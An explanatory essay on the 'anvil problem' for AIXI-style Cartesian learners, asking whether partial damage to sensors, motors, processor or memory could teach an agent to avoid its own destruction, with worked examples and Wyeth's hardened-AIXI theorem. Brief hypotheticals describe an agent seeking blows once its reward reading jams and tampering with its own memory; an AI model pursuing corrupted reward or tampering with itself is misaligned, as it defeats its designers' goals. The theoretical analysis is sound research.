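# Inferring the danger of total destruction from partial damage in Cartesian learners

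## The anvil problem and the reply from partial damage

A Cartesian learner is a learning agent whose hypotheses all describe an environment outside it that receives its actions and returns observations and rewards. None of the hypotheses describes the learner as part of that environment. The name alludes to René Descartes, who believed that the mind is a substance separate from matter. The standard example in the theory of artificial intelligence is AIXI, an idealized agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000.

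Critics argue that such an agent, once built into a physical machine, may have no good reason to protect the machine, because its own destruction is so hard for it to represent. One reply is that the learner could suffer partial damage, which would leave it still able to receive observations and act. It would notice that things went worse, and it could infer that total destruction, after which it could do neither, would be worse still. Whether that inference works depends on how the learner forms its predictions.

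### How AIXI predicts and chooses

AIXI and its environment take turns. In each cycle, AIXI sends an action, such as a limb movement, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation (a camera image, say) and a reward (a number). Rewards can be rare, as in chess, where the learner might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. AIXI and the environment exchange nothing else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Events in the game can change what the player decides to do but cannot alter the player himself.

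AIXI starts out not knowing its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts. Before any evidence arrives, the Solomonoff prior gives a program of length n bits a weight of about 2 to the power of minus n. Suppose that two programs both reproduce everything AIXI has perceived so far, and that program A is 10 bits long and program B is 13. (Real programs would be vastly longer, but only the difference in length matters.) Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1. If no other candidates remained, AIXI would give A's next prediction a probability of 8/9 and B's a probability of 1/9. AIXI learns by eliminating programs, so as soon as a percept matches B's output but not A's, only B remains. Percepts that match both programs' output leave the ratio at 8 to 1, however many arrive.

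Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, condensed the simplest version of AIXI's rule for choosing actions into a single line. It is easier to follow in two steps. The first gives a weight to every possible history:

$$W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m}) = \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The second uses those weights to pick the action for the present cycle, k:

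$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{e_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{e_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} W(e_{1:m} \mid a_{1:m})\,(r_k + \dots + r_m)$$

In the first formula, q is a program, ℓ(q) is its length in bits, and U is the universal computer that runs it. Each e is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward r, and the subscript 1:m means "from cycle 1 to cycle m". W is the sum of the weights of all programs that print exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ when AIXI's actions are a₁ to aₘ. The second formula is easiest to read from the right. The last bracket adds up the rewards from the present cycle to the final cycle m, which is fixed in advance by the designer, and W weights that total. Further left, each Σ averages over the percepts possible in a cycle, and each "max" picks the best action for that cycle given the percepts received by then. The "arg max" at the front returns the first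 action of the best plan. AIXI takes that action, receives a real percept, and repeats the calculation.

No computer can evaluate this exactly. A variant called AIXItl, which caps the programs' length and running time, is computable but still far too slow to be practical. Saying that AIXI "believes" something is shorthand for saying that programs that print it hold most of the weight.

### The anvil

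The anvil problem concerns what AIXI would do if it controlled a robot with an anvil within reach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, predicted that AIXI and AIXItl would eventually "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens". His reason was that neither can represent an outside event that changes its own computation. Joshua Fox's *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the Alignment Forum's wiki, credits the argument to Yudkowsky and dates his comment on it to March 2008.

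The formula shows fairly clearly what he meant. Every "max" after the present cycle stands for a choice that AIXI will make later, and no program's output can remove any of those choices. Fox notes that, under the definition, AIXI keeps picking the best action through the final cycle, even when the machine running it has predictably been destroyed before then.

Rob Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, developed the point at length. He wrote the piece as a dialogue between "Rob", who speaks for Yudkowsky and himself, and "Xia", an invented defender of AIXI whose opinions he is careful not to pin on Hutter. Xia asks what AIXI will expect to experience just after the anvil lands. That depends on its past, Rob answers. If it has spent its life in a laboratory, it will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed grit on its camera lens, it might predict a clearer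 view once the lens is out of the way. It might even predict that it will fly, with no body left to weigh it down. All of these are forecasts of percepts. AIXI weighs what it would perceive after the smash, and whether it would perceive anything never comes up. (That is a little too strong for some definitions of AIXI, which leave a gap in the probabilities for the case that the percepts stop.)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, leaving the anvil alone earns a certain 0.5, and only the next cycle counts. After the anvil drops, program A prints a reward of 1, while program B prints a black image and a reward of 0. Because B is three bits longer than A, A has probability 8/9 and dropping the anvil has an expected reward of about 0.89, so AIXI drops it. If B were instead three bits shorter than A, the expected reward would be about 0.11, and AIXI would leave the anvil alone.

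So the anvil problem gives a reason to worry that AIXI will destroy itself, but it doesn't prove that it will. The outcome depends on how much weight AIXI gives to each program that reproduces its past percepts. Shorter programs get more weight, and the past percepts may contain nothing that favors the program that is right about anvils.

### The reply

Xia thinks AIXI should be able to learn that letting its body be destroyed is bad. It should be easy, Xia says, to give AIXI evidence that its actions are useless when its motor is dead. AIXI then knows from experience that a dead motor causes "its actions to have less of an impact on its reward inputs", and destroying the body destroys the motor too.

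Xia is fictional, but real people have held similar views. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, Cole Wyeth gave a rough summary of what Hutter had told him. According to this summary, the anvil problem will not matter in practice because an agent that uses its camera to watch itself act will form a model of its hardware, except perhaps of the part that produces and stores its actions.

Xia's reply takes only a few lines of the dialogue and runs several claims together. Set out in full, it has four steps:

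1. Damage leaves traces in the learner's percepts.
2. The learner finds a law that links damage to loss.
3. The law extends to total destruction.
4. The predicted loss makes the learner avoid destruction.

A robot from Hutter's 2012 article can illustrate them. Hutter imagined Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO with AIXI for a brain. Its observations come from a camera, a microphone and other sensors, and its actions drive a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward combines marks from a teacher with a measure of the robot's "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts.

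Suppose a stone jams this robot's right elbow. AIXI sends the same action as yesterday, and the camera shows the arm moving half as far. The reward also drops, either immediately, if the designers tied it to the elbow's condition, or later, when the teacher finds the boxes unsorted. AIXI's history now contains evidence of the damage. AIXI could infer nothing from harm that changed neither its observations nor its rewards. The example also places the damage away from the processor, because tampering there could alter AIXI's choice of actions or its memory of past percepts, which would corrupt the history.

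Over the following months a knee gives out, then the gripper, and the teacher repairs each in turn. A program could reproduce this history by listing the mishaps, but each one listed makes the program longer. A program with a general rule, that the robot's actions achieve less the worse the condition of its body, may cover all of them in fewer bits, and the Solomonoff prior gives shorter programs more weight. A learner with this prior is best at finding rules of this kind, and Bensinger does not dispute this.

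The step to total destruction is harder because no surviving agent has a record of having been destroyed. AIXI can learn that one bad joint reduces reward a little and that three reduce it more, but it has to go beyond its data to predict what a robot flattened by an anvil would earn, even if applying the same rule seems natural. Rob Bensinger objects to this extrapolation, arguing that AIXI might predict that its actions will reach the world by some other route once the clumsy body is gone. He also argues from simplicity that programs predicting an irrevocable end will tend to lose out to shorter ones.

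AIXI picks the action with the highest expected reward, so whether it avoids the anvil depends on the rewards at stake and on how much weight it gives to programs that predict a reward of 0. In the example, leaving the anvil alone earns a sure 0.5, and the rival programs predict a reward of 1 otherwise. AIXI therefore holds back only if the programs that predict 0 carry more than half of the weight. If leaving the anvil alone earned 0.9, a little over a tenth would be enough. A fairly weak suspicion about anvils will keep a learner safe if it is already doing well, but a learner that is doing badly needs to be much surer of the danger.

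### Believing in death and avoiding destruction

People arguing about the anvil often confuse whether the learner can believe that it will die with whether it will act to avoid being destroyed. Xia's reply is about how the learner acts. A robot that goes through all four steps predicts roughly "very little reward from here on" and stays away from anvils, without ever needing a hypothesis on which it ceases to exist. Program B in the example doesn't represent the robot ceasing to exist either, because the black image and the zero it prints are still a percept.

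Agents that are equally wrong about death can also behave in opposite ways. In a list of open questions about the AIXI robot, Hutter considers whether it would commit suicide. He thinks this is likely if the robot's upbringing has led it to expect heaven, by which he means maximal reward forever, and unlikely if it expects hell. In both cases the robot wrongly believes that its experience will continue.

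In the dialogue, Xia suggests raising AIXI in a simulated hell so that it will expect to return there if it loses its body. Xia cares less about why AIXI fears death than about whether the fear guides what it does. Rob objects that a false belief planted to produce one good habit will affect the agent's other predictions, making it fragile and hard to predict. He says an agent with sound beliefs and almost any goal will find its own reasons to fear death.

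This objection has less force against the reply from partial damage than against the simulated hell. The law that the robot learns from damage to its elbow and knee correctly predicts that a crushed robot loses its influence on the reward. The robot is wrong to expect that the learner will still exist afterwards and receive zero reward, but it is not obvious that this error would do much harm elsewhere.

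Some readers doubted that there is any deeper belief to have. The commenter Cyan wrote that nobody can grasp what it is like not to exist, and that an AI only needs to know that it will neither learn nor act after death. Bensinger answered that an agent which sees itself as part of nature can consider states of the world that do not include it, which a Cartesian agent cannot do directly. He wrote that even a program that halts amounts to a prediction that everything ends, including AIXI, rather than a prediction that the world continues without AIXI. Cyan replied that the programs model a whole universe and can certainly contain states without the agent.

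Cyan is right that a program can simulate a laboratory with a wrecked robot on the floor. But the program enters AIXI's calculation only through the percepts it prints, and after the wreck it has to print something or stop. The formula cannot represent the fact that the wrecked robot was the learner. Bensinger therefore has the stronger argument about what AIXI can believe. The reply from partial damage depends only on how AIXI would act, which this argument leaves open.

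### A bad prior or too little data

In a comment, Bensinger distinguished errors that come from a biased prior from errors that come from "small or biased data sets". A Cartesian might drop an anvil on its own head because of the first kind of error, and a newborn that has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone might do so because of the second. He was answering a reader who thought that an imperfect pain signal, like the one that keeps most humans alive, would be enough for AIXI. That reader was content to count accidents, while Bensinger wanted to know why they happen.

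Ignorance alone is a weak complaint against AIXI, because only an agent that already knows the true environment, which the theory calls AIMU, could avoid every error due to missing data, and nobody can build a machine that knows everything. AIXI is supposed to make errors only because its data are insufficient, never because it started from bad assumptions. Bensinger argues that a physical AIXI would also make errors of the second kind. He thought the difference between ignorance and bad assumptions mattered in practice because a sufficiently smart machine that modifies itself should be able to reduce its own ignorance, but might never correct a bias in the prior that guides all its corrections.

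Cyan countered that real children make this very kind of mistake, and that his or her own would long since have been maimed or killed by it if their parents had not taken precautions and kept watch. Bensinger agreed, and wrote that if AIXI starts off without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one, then his criticism is "very wrong". The question for him was whether AIXI ever develops that conception.

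The reply from partial damage holds that the anvil is a beginner's mistake, and that enough minor damage will teach the learner to avoid it. The early steps of this reply are plausible, because each jam or breakage gives the learner data that rule out programs that mispredict partial damage. But if two programs make the same predictions about partial damage and different ones about the anvil, no amount of partial damage will change the ratio of their probabilities, which is set by their lengths. What the surviving programs predict about destruction therefore depends on the prior, which Bensinger blames for the problem.

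The known guarantees about AIXI's learning do not cover this case either. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally does not learn the value of actions it has not tried. For a robot that has never dropped an anvil on itself, doing so is an untried action. Hutter described it as an open question whether an AIXI robot could learn self-preservation or whether parts of it would have to be innate.

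## Damage to sensors and motors

The reply that a learner can infer the danger of total destruction from partial damage assumes that the learner can notice and describe a fault. AIXI can describe a fault if some program outputs what the damaged robot would perceive. Such a program exists for ordinary faults in cameras and limbs, and it is usually the program that predicted the robot's perceptions before the fault, with a short addition.

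### Dead pixels, a cloudy lens and a weak arm

Suppose the robot's camera has a million pixels, and a rectangular block of them goes permanently black at step 300. The program that had been right so far prints the full image, so the first damaged image rules it out. A program that prints the same images with the block blacked out from step 300 onward still fits the data, and it isn't much longer. Specifying one pixel among a million takes about 20 bits, so two opposite corners of the rectangle take about 40, and the starting step and the instruction to black out the block add a few dozen more. Listing fifty scattered dead pixels individually would take about 1,000 bits.

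A black patch in the camera image could also be a black object in the room. AIXI can tell the difference once the robot turns its head, because an object moves across the image while dead pixels stay in place. A program that models a fixed patch as an object has to move that object with every turn of the head, which takes more instructions than modeling a faulty camera.

As a lens clouds, each pixel picks up more light from its neighbors, so edges gradually soften and contrast falls across the whole image. One blurring rule, with a number for how fast the clouding advances, can reproduce thousands of such images. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, laofmoonster described a similar case, in which AIXI holds a magnifying glass up to its camera. Everything except the glass turns upside down, but AIXI finds that it is still on the ground and the lights are still overhead, so it concludes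 that the glass is filtering the image. The commenter then asked what the difference was between reading glasses and retinas. There is hardly any difference for AIXI, because its program applies a filter to a scene and prints the result whether or not the filter is part of the robot's body. AIXI can therefore describe damage to its body without any notion that the body is its own.

A weakened arm affects only the images that follow certain actions. When AIXI commands the arm to lift a heavy box, the camera shows the box still on the floor. The program that matches these images halves the force of each command before computing what happens next. This program and the old one output the same images for light boxes, so AIXI learns of the weakness only when it tries to lift something heavy.

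### The swapped arms

Bensinger claimed that AIXI cannot reason about changes to the machine it runs on. He also posted anonymous comments from three AIXI researchers, one of whom disputed this claim. The researcher imagined AIXI running on a chip inside a robot. In environment A, action a₁ stretches out the left arm and a₂ the right. If A is changed so that after step 718 a₁ has the effect that a₂ used to have, the result is another environment, and if the change is computable, AIXI already has a program for it. AIXI will still record a₁ as the action it took, but it will observe the right arm stretching out.

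The argument covers all four faults. Write q(a₁, …, aₜ) for the percept that program q prints at step t. Let f be a rule that turns each action AIXI chose into the action that the body carries out, and let g be a rule that turns each percept an undamaged robot would have received into the one that AIXI gets. Both rules may depend on the step. The damaged environment is then

$$q'(a_1,\dots,a_t) = g_t\big(q(f_1(a_1),\dots,f_t(a_t))\big)$$

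If f and g are computable, q′ is also a program. Its length is at most the combined length of q, f and g, plus a small constant for joining them. Dead pixels and a cloudy lens are examples of g. A weak arm and swapped controls are examples of f. Such a physical change between the chosen action and the executed one is called action corruption.

Suppose the robot has used both arms often during the first 718 steps, and extending program A to swap them afterwards takes 20 more bits, about ten of them for the number 718. Before step 719, the extended program has about a millionth of A's weight, so AIXI sends a₁ and expects the left arm to move. The right arm moves instead. At step 720, AIXI tries a₂, and the left arm moves. The table shows what five programs predict.

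| Addition to program A | Extra bits | Arm predicted at step 719 (a₁) | Arm predicted at step 720 (a₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Left | Right |
| Swap the arms after step 719 | 20 | Left | Left |
| Swap the arms after step 718 | 20 | Right | Left |
| Swap the arms at step 719 only | 22 | Right | Right |
| After step 718, both actions move the right arm | 22 | Right | Right |

The observation at step 719 eliminates two of the five remaining programs: the unchanged program A and the one whose swap comes a step too late. Programs with an earlier swap had failed long before, while the arms still worked normally. Of the three left, the correct one is two bits shorter than each of the others, so it has four times the weight of either, and AIXI gives a probability of 2/3 to the left arm moving at step 720. When the left arm does move, only the correct program remains. Its tiny initial weight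 did not matter, because all the programs with more weight had failed.

Some surviving programs are not in the table, such as one that swaps the arms back at step 5,000, but they are longer and have little weight. If the camera had started flipping its images from left to right, the wrong arm would also seem to move, but the door and the shelves would have changed sides too.

The specialist added that the program with the swap at step 718 was the correct hypothesis from the start. For 718 steps, AIXI predicted well with a simpler program that was wrong about the future. AIXI does not need a new kind of hypothesis when the damage happens.

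Faults can also be random. Wyeth and Hutter define an environment by the probability it gives to each series of percepts, given the agent's actions. Suppose a loose cable makes the arm ignore one command in ten. After nine successes and one failure, the weight of an environment with a 10% failure rate has grown by a factor of about 40 relative to one with a 50% failure rate. The specialist accepted that if a change follows no computable rule, neither AIXI nor any computable agent can understand it.

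This seems to me to settle whether AIXI can represent faults in its sensors and motors.

 The specialist applied the same argument to changes in the chip, where it runs into further difficulties because the chip also computes AIXI's choices.

### When a fault costs reward

The swap of the robot's arms is clearly visible in AIXI's history, but AIXI learns almost nothing about danger from it. After step 720, AIXI sends a₂ wherever it used to send a₁, and the robot works as well as before. If every correct reach earns a reward of 1, AIXI loses a point or two in total. A weakened arm, however, does lasting harm, because no choice of actions will lift the heavy box. A clouded lens can make two different labels look alike, and no later calculation on the image will separate them.

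Even this lasting harm matters to AIXI only through its effect on reward. An AIXI that expected the same rewards as before would be indifferent to its camera going completely black. So the first step of the reply holds only if the damage lowers the reward directly or makes reward harder to get.

The commenter lmm argued this point under *The Problem with AIXI*. Another commenter, itaibn0, had imagined an AIXI running on several machines in different places, all sharing their data. When one machine breaks, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. lmm replied with a case in which AIXI loses the building that houses its machine in New York, so New York looks black and AIXI's motors there stop working. lmm granted that AIXI can infer that the city still exists, and that losing a similar building elsewhere would black out that city too. "But how does it care?" lmm asked, distinguishing a blank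 view of New York from a lower chance of achieving its goals. lmm allowed that AIXI might notice that its goals are easier to achieve where the building still stands, but said it would have no way to treat the machine differently from an ally that happened to be helping.

itaibn0 replied that lmm had just answered the question. If losing machines did not make AIXI's goals harder to achieve, even an agent that understood itself as a physical object should not particularly care about losing them. AIXI would also have much finer control over its own machines than over an ordinary ally. And if some ally always reported truthfully and did whatever AIXI requested, itaibn0 saw nothing wrong with AIXI valuing it like a part of itself.

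itaibn0 has the better of this exchange. If New York used to bring in three of every ten points of reward, AIXI's history after the loss shows a drop of 30 percent, and its rule needs nothing more in order to count the loss as bad. If the points from New York keep arriving, AIXI has no reason to care.

How quickly a learner finds out that damage is bad depends on where its reward comes from. The specialist's robot had a chip that could receive rewards by radio. Suppose a box-sorting robot gets all its reward through such a chip, from a teacher who sends 1 for each correctly sorted box and 0 for each mistake. A second robot's reward is half the teacher's mark and half a reading of its body's condition, from 0 to 1. Both robots sort 95 boxes out of 100 correctly. Then their lenses cloud over, and the condition reading falls from 1 to 0.8.

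| Average reward per box | Reward sent by radio | Reward partly read from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Before the damage | 0.95 | 0.975 |
| After it, if the robot can sort by weight instead | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| After it, if the robot sorts only 70 boxes in 100 correctly | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The robot that reads its own condition loses reward as soon as the lens clouds, even if it sorts as well as before. The timing makes the cause fairly easy to find. The radio robot learns that the clouding is bad only if its work suffers, and only after a run of mistakes. Harder boxes or a stricter teacher could also lead to those mistakes.

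When the reward is read from the body, damage can make the reading wrong. If a blow jams the condition reading at 1, the robot's history contains a blow followed by a higher reward, and AIXI may seek more blows. The robot that receives its reward by radio avoids this error as long as the signal arrives unchanged. It could still learn that damage is harmless if its teacher responds to a weak arm by giving it lighter boxes and the same rewards. Designers can choose body readings that work like pain, but without them a learner has to discover that damage is bad through tasks that use the parts it should protect.

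### Watching itself act

A program that swaps the arms after step 718 fits the past but doesn't predict the next fault. To avoid damage, AIXI has to connect the damage with something it can foresee. Hutter expects AIXI to do this by watching itself through its camera. In a comment under *The Problem with AIXI*, Wyeth compares this to writing on paper, where you can read the words and see your own hand holding the pen.

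The robot's camera shows an arm moving after each command. AIXI's programs have to print those images, and the shortest way to print thousands of images of an arm is probably to simulate an arm, with joints, a reach and a limit on what it can lift. Suppose that at step 718 a technician opened a panel in front of the camera and crossed two wires. A program in which crossed wires swap the arms does not have to include the number 718, because it already has to print the image of the technician at work. This makes it about ten bits shorter than a program that stores the time of the fault, and the difference grows by roughly as much with each later fault that has a visible cause. It also predicts what will happen the next time someone crosses the wires.

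In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia proposes speeding up this learning with barely safe tampering, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. A camera cannot see itself, but the commenter matheist suggested putting AIXI in front of a mirror, letting it wiggle its motors, and lighting up a smiley face whenever it received a reward.

Bensinger accepts part of this. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob agrees that AIXI will notice how its decisions correlate with its body's movements and with what happens next, although it will still treat the decisions as separate from the physical causes of the movements. Bensinger was more pessimistic in the comments. The commenter Peterdjones pointed out that a powerful AI would probably run on a huge server farm and act through a remote-controlled body, so its mind would survive an anvil dropped on the body. Bensinger replied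 that AIXI would still be unusually bad at working out for itself that it should not destroy its motor or its robot, and even worse if it could not perceive most of its hardware.

He is right that hidden hardware makes the problem harder, since AIXI cannot link a fault to a cause it never perceives. But it is unclear why AIXI should be unusually bad at learning about motors. If it wrecked one body and received another, its history would include the lost reward, just as it would after the loss of New York. The specialist's argument also implies that AIXI has programs for a motor that does not respond to its commands.

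Hutter's exception is the part of the hardware that produces and stores the actions. According to Wyeth, AIXI may not find a short description of its own actions, though it will find one for their visible results. This is because, in Wyeth and Hutter's definition, a program takes the actions up to step t as input and outputs the percept for that step. A program therefore gains no weight by modeling how the actions were produced.

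## Damage to the processor and to memory

AIXI has a harder time learning about Hutter's exception, the hardware that computes and stores its actions, than about a camera or an arm. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives an example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's processor and makes it misbehave. Wyeth argues that AIXI would keep going back into those rooms instead of learning to avoid them, each time planning to behave properly.

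AIXI predicts its percepts but plans its actions. Its formula assumes that the record of percepts will stay intact and that AIXI will always calculate the best action from it. A program that models the environment can describe a world that ignores every action after AIXI's chip cracks at step 500, but it cannot describe AIXI choosing badly, because it receives the actions as input. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, hold that an agent inside its environment must reason about itself as a physical system "made of parts that can be modified", which AIXI's formula does not allow.

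Some side effects of computing are easier to learn about. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a game in which an agent may take one prize from a box or crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking it requires a very long calculation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. Wyeth thinks an approximation of AIXI that controls its own computations would learn from experience how they affect the thermometer. Wyeth would change the game so that the heat makes the processor produce unintended decisions, which AIXI would not learn to predict.

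### A sensor on the memory cells

In *The Problem with AIXI*, Xia suggests letting AIXItl observe its own memory. Designers would attach a scanner that reads each of AIXItl's transistors as a 0 or a 1 and adds the results to its observations as an extra stream. AIXItl could then learn how its internal states correlate with its body and surroundings, and Xia thinks this is all it needs.

Rob replies that AIXI could predict the scanner's readings correctly and still be certain that damage to its body will never corrupt its memories. It would keep assuming that its future actions result from updating on its present memories, because the equation is written that way.

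The scanner doesn't help much. Suppose the robot touched a hot pipe at step 300 and received a reward of 0, and a stray particle later turns the stored 0 into a 1. The scanner reads the cell and reports a 1, which AIXI may well have predicted. But AIXI throws out the program that was right about the pipe, because that program printed a 0 at step 300 and the stored history now has a 1. The remaining programs all print a 1 there, either because they give a reward for touching hot pipes or because they contain an exception for that step. Earlier scans that showed a 0 in the cell don't bring the right program back, because AIXI tests its programs against its history and has no way to test the history itself.

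Erased memories cause a different problem. Rob grants that designers can let AIXI tamper with its recent memories and punish it for doing so, but he points out that this teaches little if the tampering makes AIXI forget the tampering. (Xia's answer is to punish AIXI earlier, as it gets close, which makes the lesson depend on the designers.)

Suppose the robot holds a magnet near its memory and erases its record of the last ten steps. During those steps its reward fell from 0.8 to 0.2 per step, so the magnet reduced its total reward by six points. In the history that remains, the clock on the wall jumps ahead and the boxes change position between one step and the next. AIXI needs a program that reproduces this jump. If the same thing happens often enough, it may find one in which magnets make clocks jump, provided its memory still holds an image of the magnet approaching. But the low rewards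 were erased along with the steps, so AIXI has no evidence that those steps were bad.

AIXI will notice the harm only if it outlasts the gap. If the magnet also bent the gripper, the reward stays low afterwards and AIXI records the loss, though possibly not what caused it. The reply from partial damage starts from the claim that damage leaves traces in the learner's percepts, but memory is the one part of the robot where damage can erase the traces it leaves.

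### Actions that AIXI did not choose

Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether tampering with the processor could teach AIXI that its thinking is physical. People can learn this about themselves, because electrodes in the brain change a person's behavior. The disagreement turned out to come from a gap in AIXI's definition.

The definition determines what AIXI does after any history that its own choices could have produced, but not after a history containing an action it would not have chosen. Action corruption can produce histories of the second kind. When the robot's arms were swapped, its memory stored the action AIXI had chosen, so AIXI could see that a₁ no longer moved the left arm. If radiation changes the action inside the processor, the memory may instead store the changed action, which matches the robot's movement.

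The usual way to fill the gap is to accept the stored actions and choose the best action from there. Write π for AIXI's rule for turning a history into its next action, with some fixed way of breaking ties, and a′ for the actions that the robot carried out. The next action is then

$$a_t = \pi(a'_1e_1\dots a'_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

Wyeth compares this to a video game that a friend plays badly while AIXI watches the screen and the buttons. AIXI learns nothing about how the game works from the friend's mistakes, and it has no reason to expect more of them once the friend hands it the controller. An AIXI that follows this rule treats the effects of electrodes in its processor like the friend's mistakes.

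Wyeth and Hutter's alternative ignores the stored actions. At every step, the learner goes back to the beginning and works out from the percepts alone what it would have done:

$$a^*_t = \pi(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent starts with a*₁, the action it would choose with no history at all. It computes a*₂ from a*₁ and the percept it actually received at step 1, and continues this way up to the current step t. It then carries out the last action in the series, unless something corrupts it. Recomputing the whole series takes about t times as long as evaluating the rule once. Wyeth later named this variant hardened AIXI, after the radiation hardening of electronics.

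Wyeth suspects that people are closer to hardened AIXI than to the usual version. You remember seeing your hand pick up the cup and hearing the words you spoke, but those memories are percepts. The decisions behind those actions are harder to find in memory, and you may reconstruct them afterwards. He calls this argument far from rigorous.

### A probe that flips one action

Suppose a robot has stood in front of a mirror for 1,000 steps. Action L raises its left arm and earns a reward of 1, and action R raises its right arm and earns 0. A technician then holds a probe to the processor for one step. This changes L to R before the action reaches the motors or the memory. The camera shows the probe just before contact.

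| Step | Probe | Action AIXI computed | Action carried out and stored | Arm in the mirror | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,001 | Off | L | L | Left | 1 |
| 1,002 | On | L | R | Right | 0 |
| 1,003 | Off | L | L | Left | 1 |

The usual version of AIXI has L, R, L in its history. Its old program, in which each action raises the corresponding arm and only raising the left arm gives a reward, fits all three steps. So every time the technician brings back the probe, AIXI computes L and loses another point.

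Hardened AIXI recomputes its actions as L, L, L, which rules out the old program at step 1,002. Suppose a program that swaps the arms whenever the probe touches the chip is 12 bits longer than the old one. A second program, which swaps them from step 1,002 onward, is 20 bits longer because it must store the step number. A third, which swaps them only at step 1,002, is 22 bits longer. Before step 1,003 the weights of the three programs are in the ratio 1,024 to 4 to 1, so the learner gives a high probability to L working again once the probe is gone, and it sends L. The left arm moves, which rules out the second program. When the probe comes back, hardened AIXI gives a probability of about 0.999 to another swap. It computes R, the probe turns R into L, and the robot gets its point.

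Both versions received the same percepts and had the same hypotheses. Only the treatment of the stored actions differed.

### The equivalence theorem

Wyeth proved that hardened AIXI does as well under corruption as an uncorrupted AIXI would do in a suitably altered environment. Let f give the probability that the robot carries out a′ₜ when the learner chose aₜ, given the earlier executed actions and percepts. If a learner follows policy π, the robot then follows the corrupted policy

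$$(f\circ\pi)(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},e_{<t}) = \sum_{a_t} f(a'_t \mid a'_{<t},a_t,e_{<t})\;\pi(a_t \mid a'_{<t},e_{<t})$$

The sum runs over everything the learner might have chosen. The same corruption can instead go into the environment. If μ(e₁:ₜ | a′₁:ₜ) is the probability that the real environment returns percepts e₁:ₜ to executed actions a′₁:ₜ, the extended environment is

$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \mid a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i},a_i,e_{<i})$$

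This environment takes the chosen actions as input, corrupts them, and passes the results to μ. In the video game analogy, a friend in another room hacks the controller and changes some button presses. To the player, the hacking is just part of how the game behaves.

Write π_off for hardened AIXI, and put the policy in the superscript to show who is acting in the environment. The theorem is

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}(a'_{1:t},e_{1:t}) = \mu_f^{\,\pi}(a^*_{1:t},e_{1:t})$$

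The left side is the probability that a corrupted hardened AIXI receives percepts e₁:ₜ in the real environment, summed over all the actions the robot might have carried out. The right side is the probability that an ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in the extended environment, where nothing affects its processor.

The proof relies on hardened AIXI ignoring the executed actions. The percepts alone therefore determine its choice a*ᵢ at each step, so only the a*ᵢ term remains in the corrupted policy's sum. Multiplying these terms together over all the steps, multiplying by μ, and summing over the possible executed actions gives the definition of μ_f with a* in place of a. Under the usual rule, the choice at each step would depend on the earlier executed actions, so the substitution would fail.

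The probe example has eight possible sequences of executed actions over the three steps, and only L, R, L leads to the percepts in the table. If the probe worked half the time, that sequence would make the left side of the equation 1/2. The right side would also be 1/2, because an extended environment that receives L, L, L has an even chance of swapping the middle action.

Rewards are part of the percepts, so the two learners also have the same expected reward. Wyeth takes this to mean that hardened AIXI deals optimally with any computable action corruption. That is fair as long as "optimally" means "as well as AIXI would do if the corruption were a feature of the outside world". The equation holds for any deterministic policy with the same recomputation built in, even a very bad one. The optimality comes from AIXI, which is the best policy under its own prior, and that prior includes a program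 for the extended environment whenever f and μ are computable. AIXI still has to learn what f is, and it may make a fatal mistake first. The theorem turns damage to the processor into an ordinary danger in the environment, like a cliff, which AIXI is not guaranteed to avoid.

A second limit is that the function f changes only actions, not percepts, and hardened AIXI needs its stored percepts to recompute its actions. If a particle alters the record of the hot pipe, or a magnet erases ten steps, the learner will recompute the wrong actions, and the theorem no longer applies. A temporary fault in the processor is less serious, because any wrong action it produces counts as corruption, which the learner can discover once the processor works properly again.

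Wyeth also derives a corollary for a learner whose percepts always reveal which action the robot carried out, as when it can see itself in a mirror. Only one sequence of executed actions is then compatible with the percepts, so the sum on the left has only one term. Hardened AIXI therefore loses nothing by ignoring its stored actions, because it can see what the robot did, compute what it chose, and compare the two.

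### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Anvils do not appear in the theorem. Wyeth argues informally that hardened AIXI would avoid them, assuming that somebody has built a very good physical approximation of AIXI.

Before giving the robot powerful actuators, its engineers show it a lot of data about the outside world and tamper with its processor without destroying it. The tampering interferes with the robot's visible actions according to the laws of physics. AIXI has already found programs for those laws, so it needs relatively few extra bits to describe how they affect the chip. Extended environments of this kind gain weight, and under them a falling anvil carries a serious risk of permanently corrupting the actions, possibly with a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then strongly prefers to leave the anvil alone. It only has to learn that physical events can change which actions the robot takes,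 and never has to believe that its choices depend on a brain.

The argument here depends mainly on the step from temporary to permanent corruption, which no theorem supports. The learner never observes lasting corruption from a harmless probe, so the conclusion depends on the prior, as it did for the jammed elbow.

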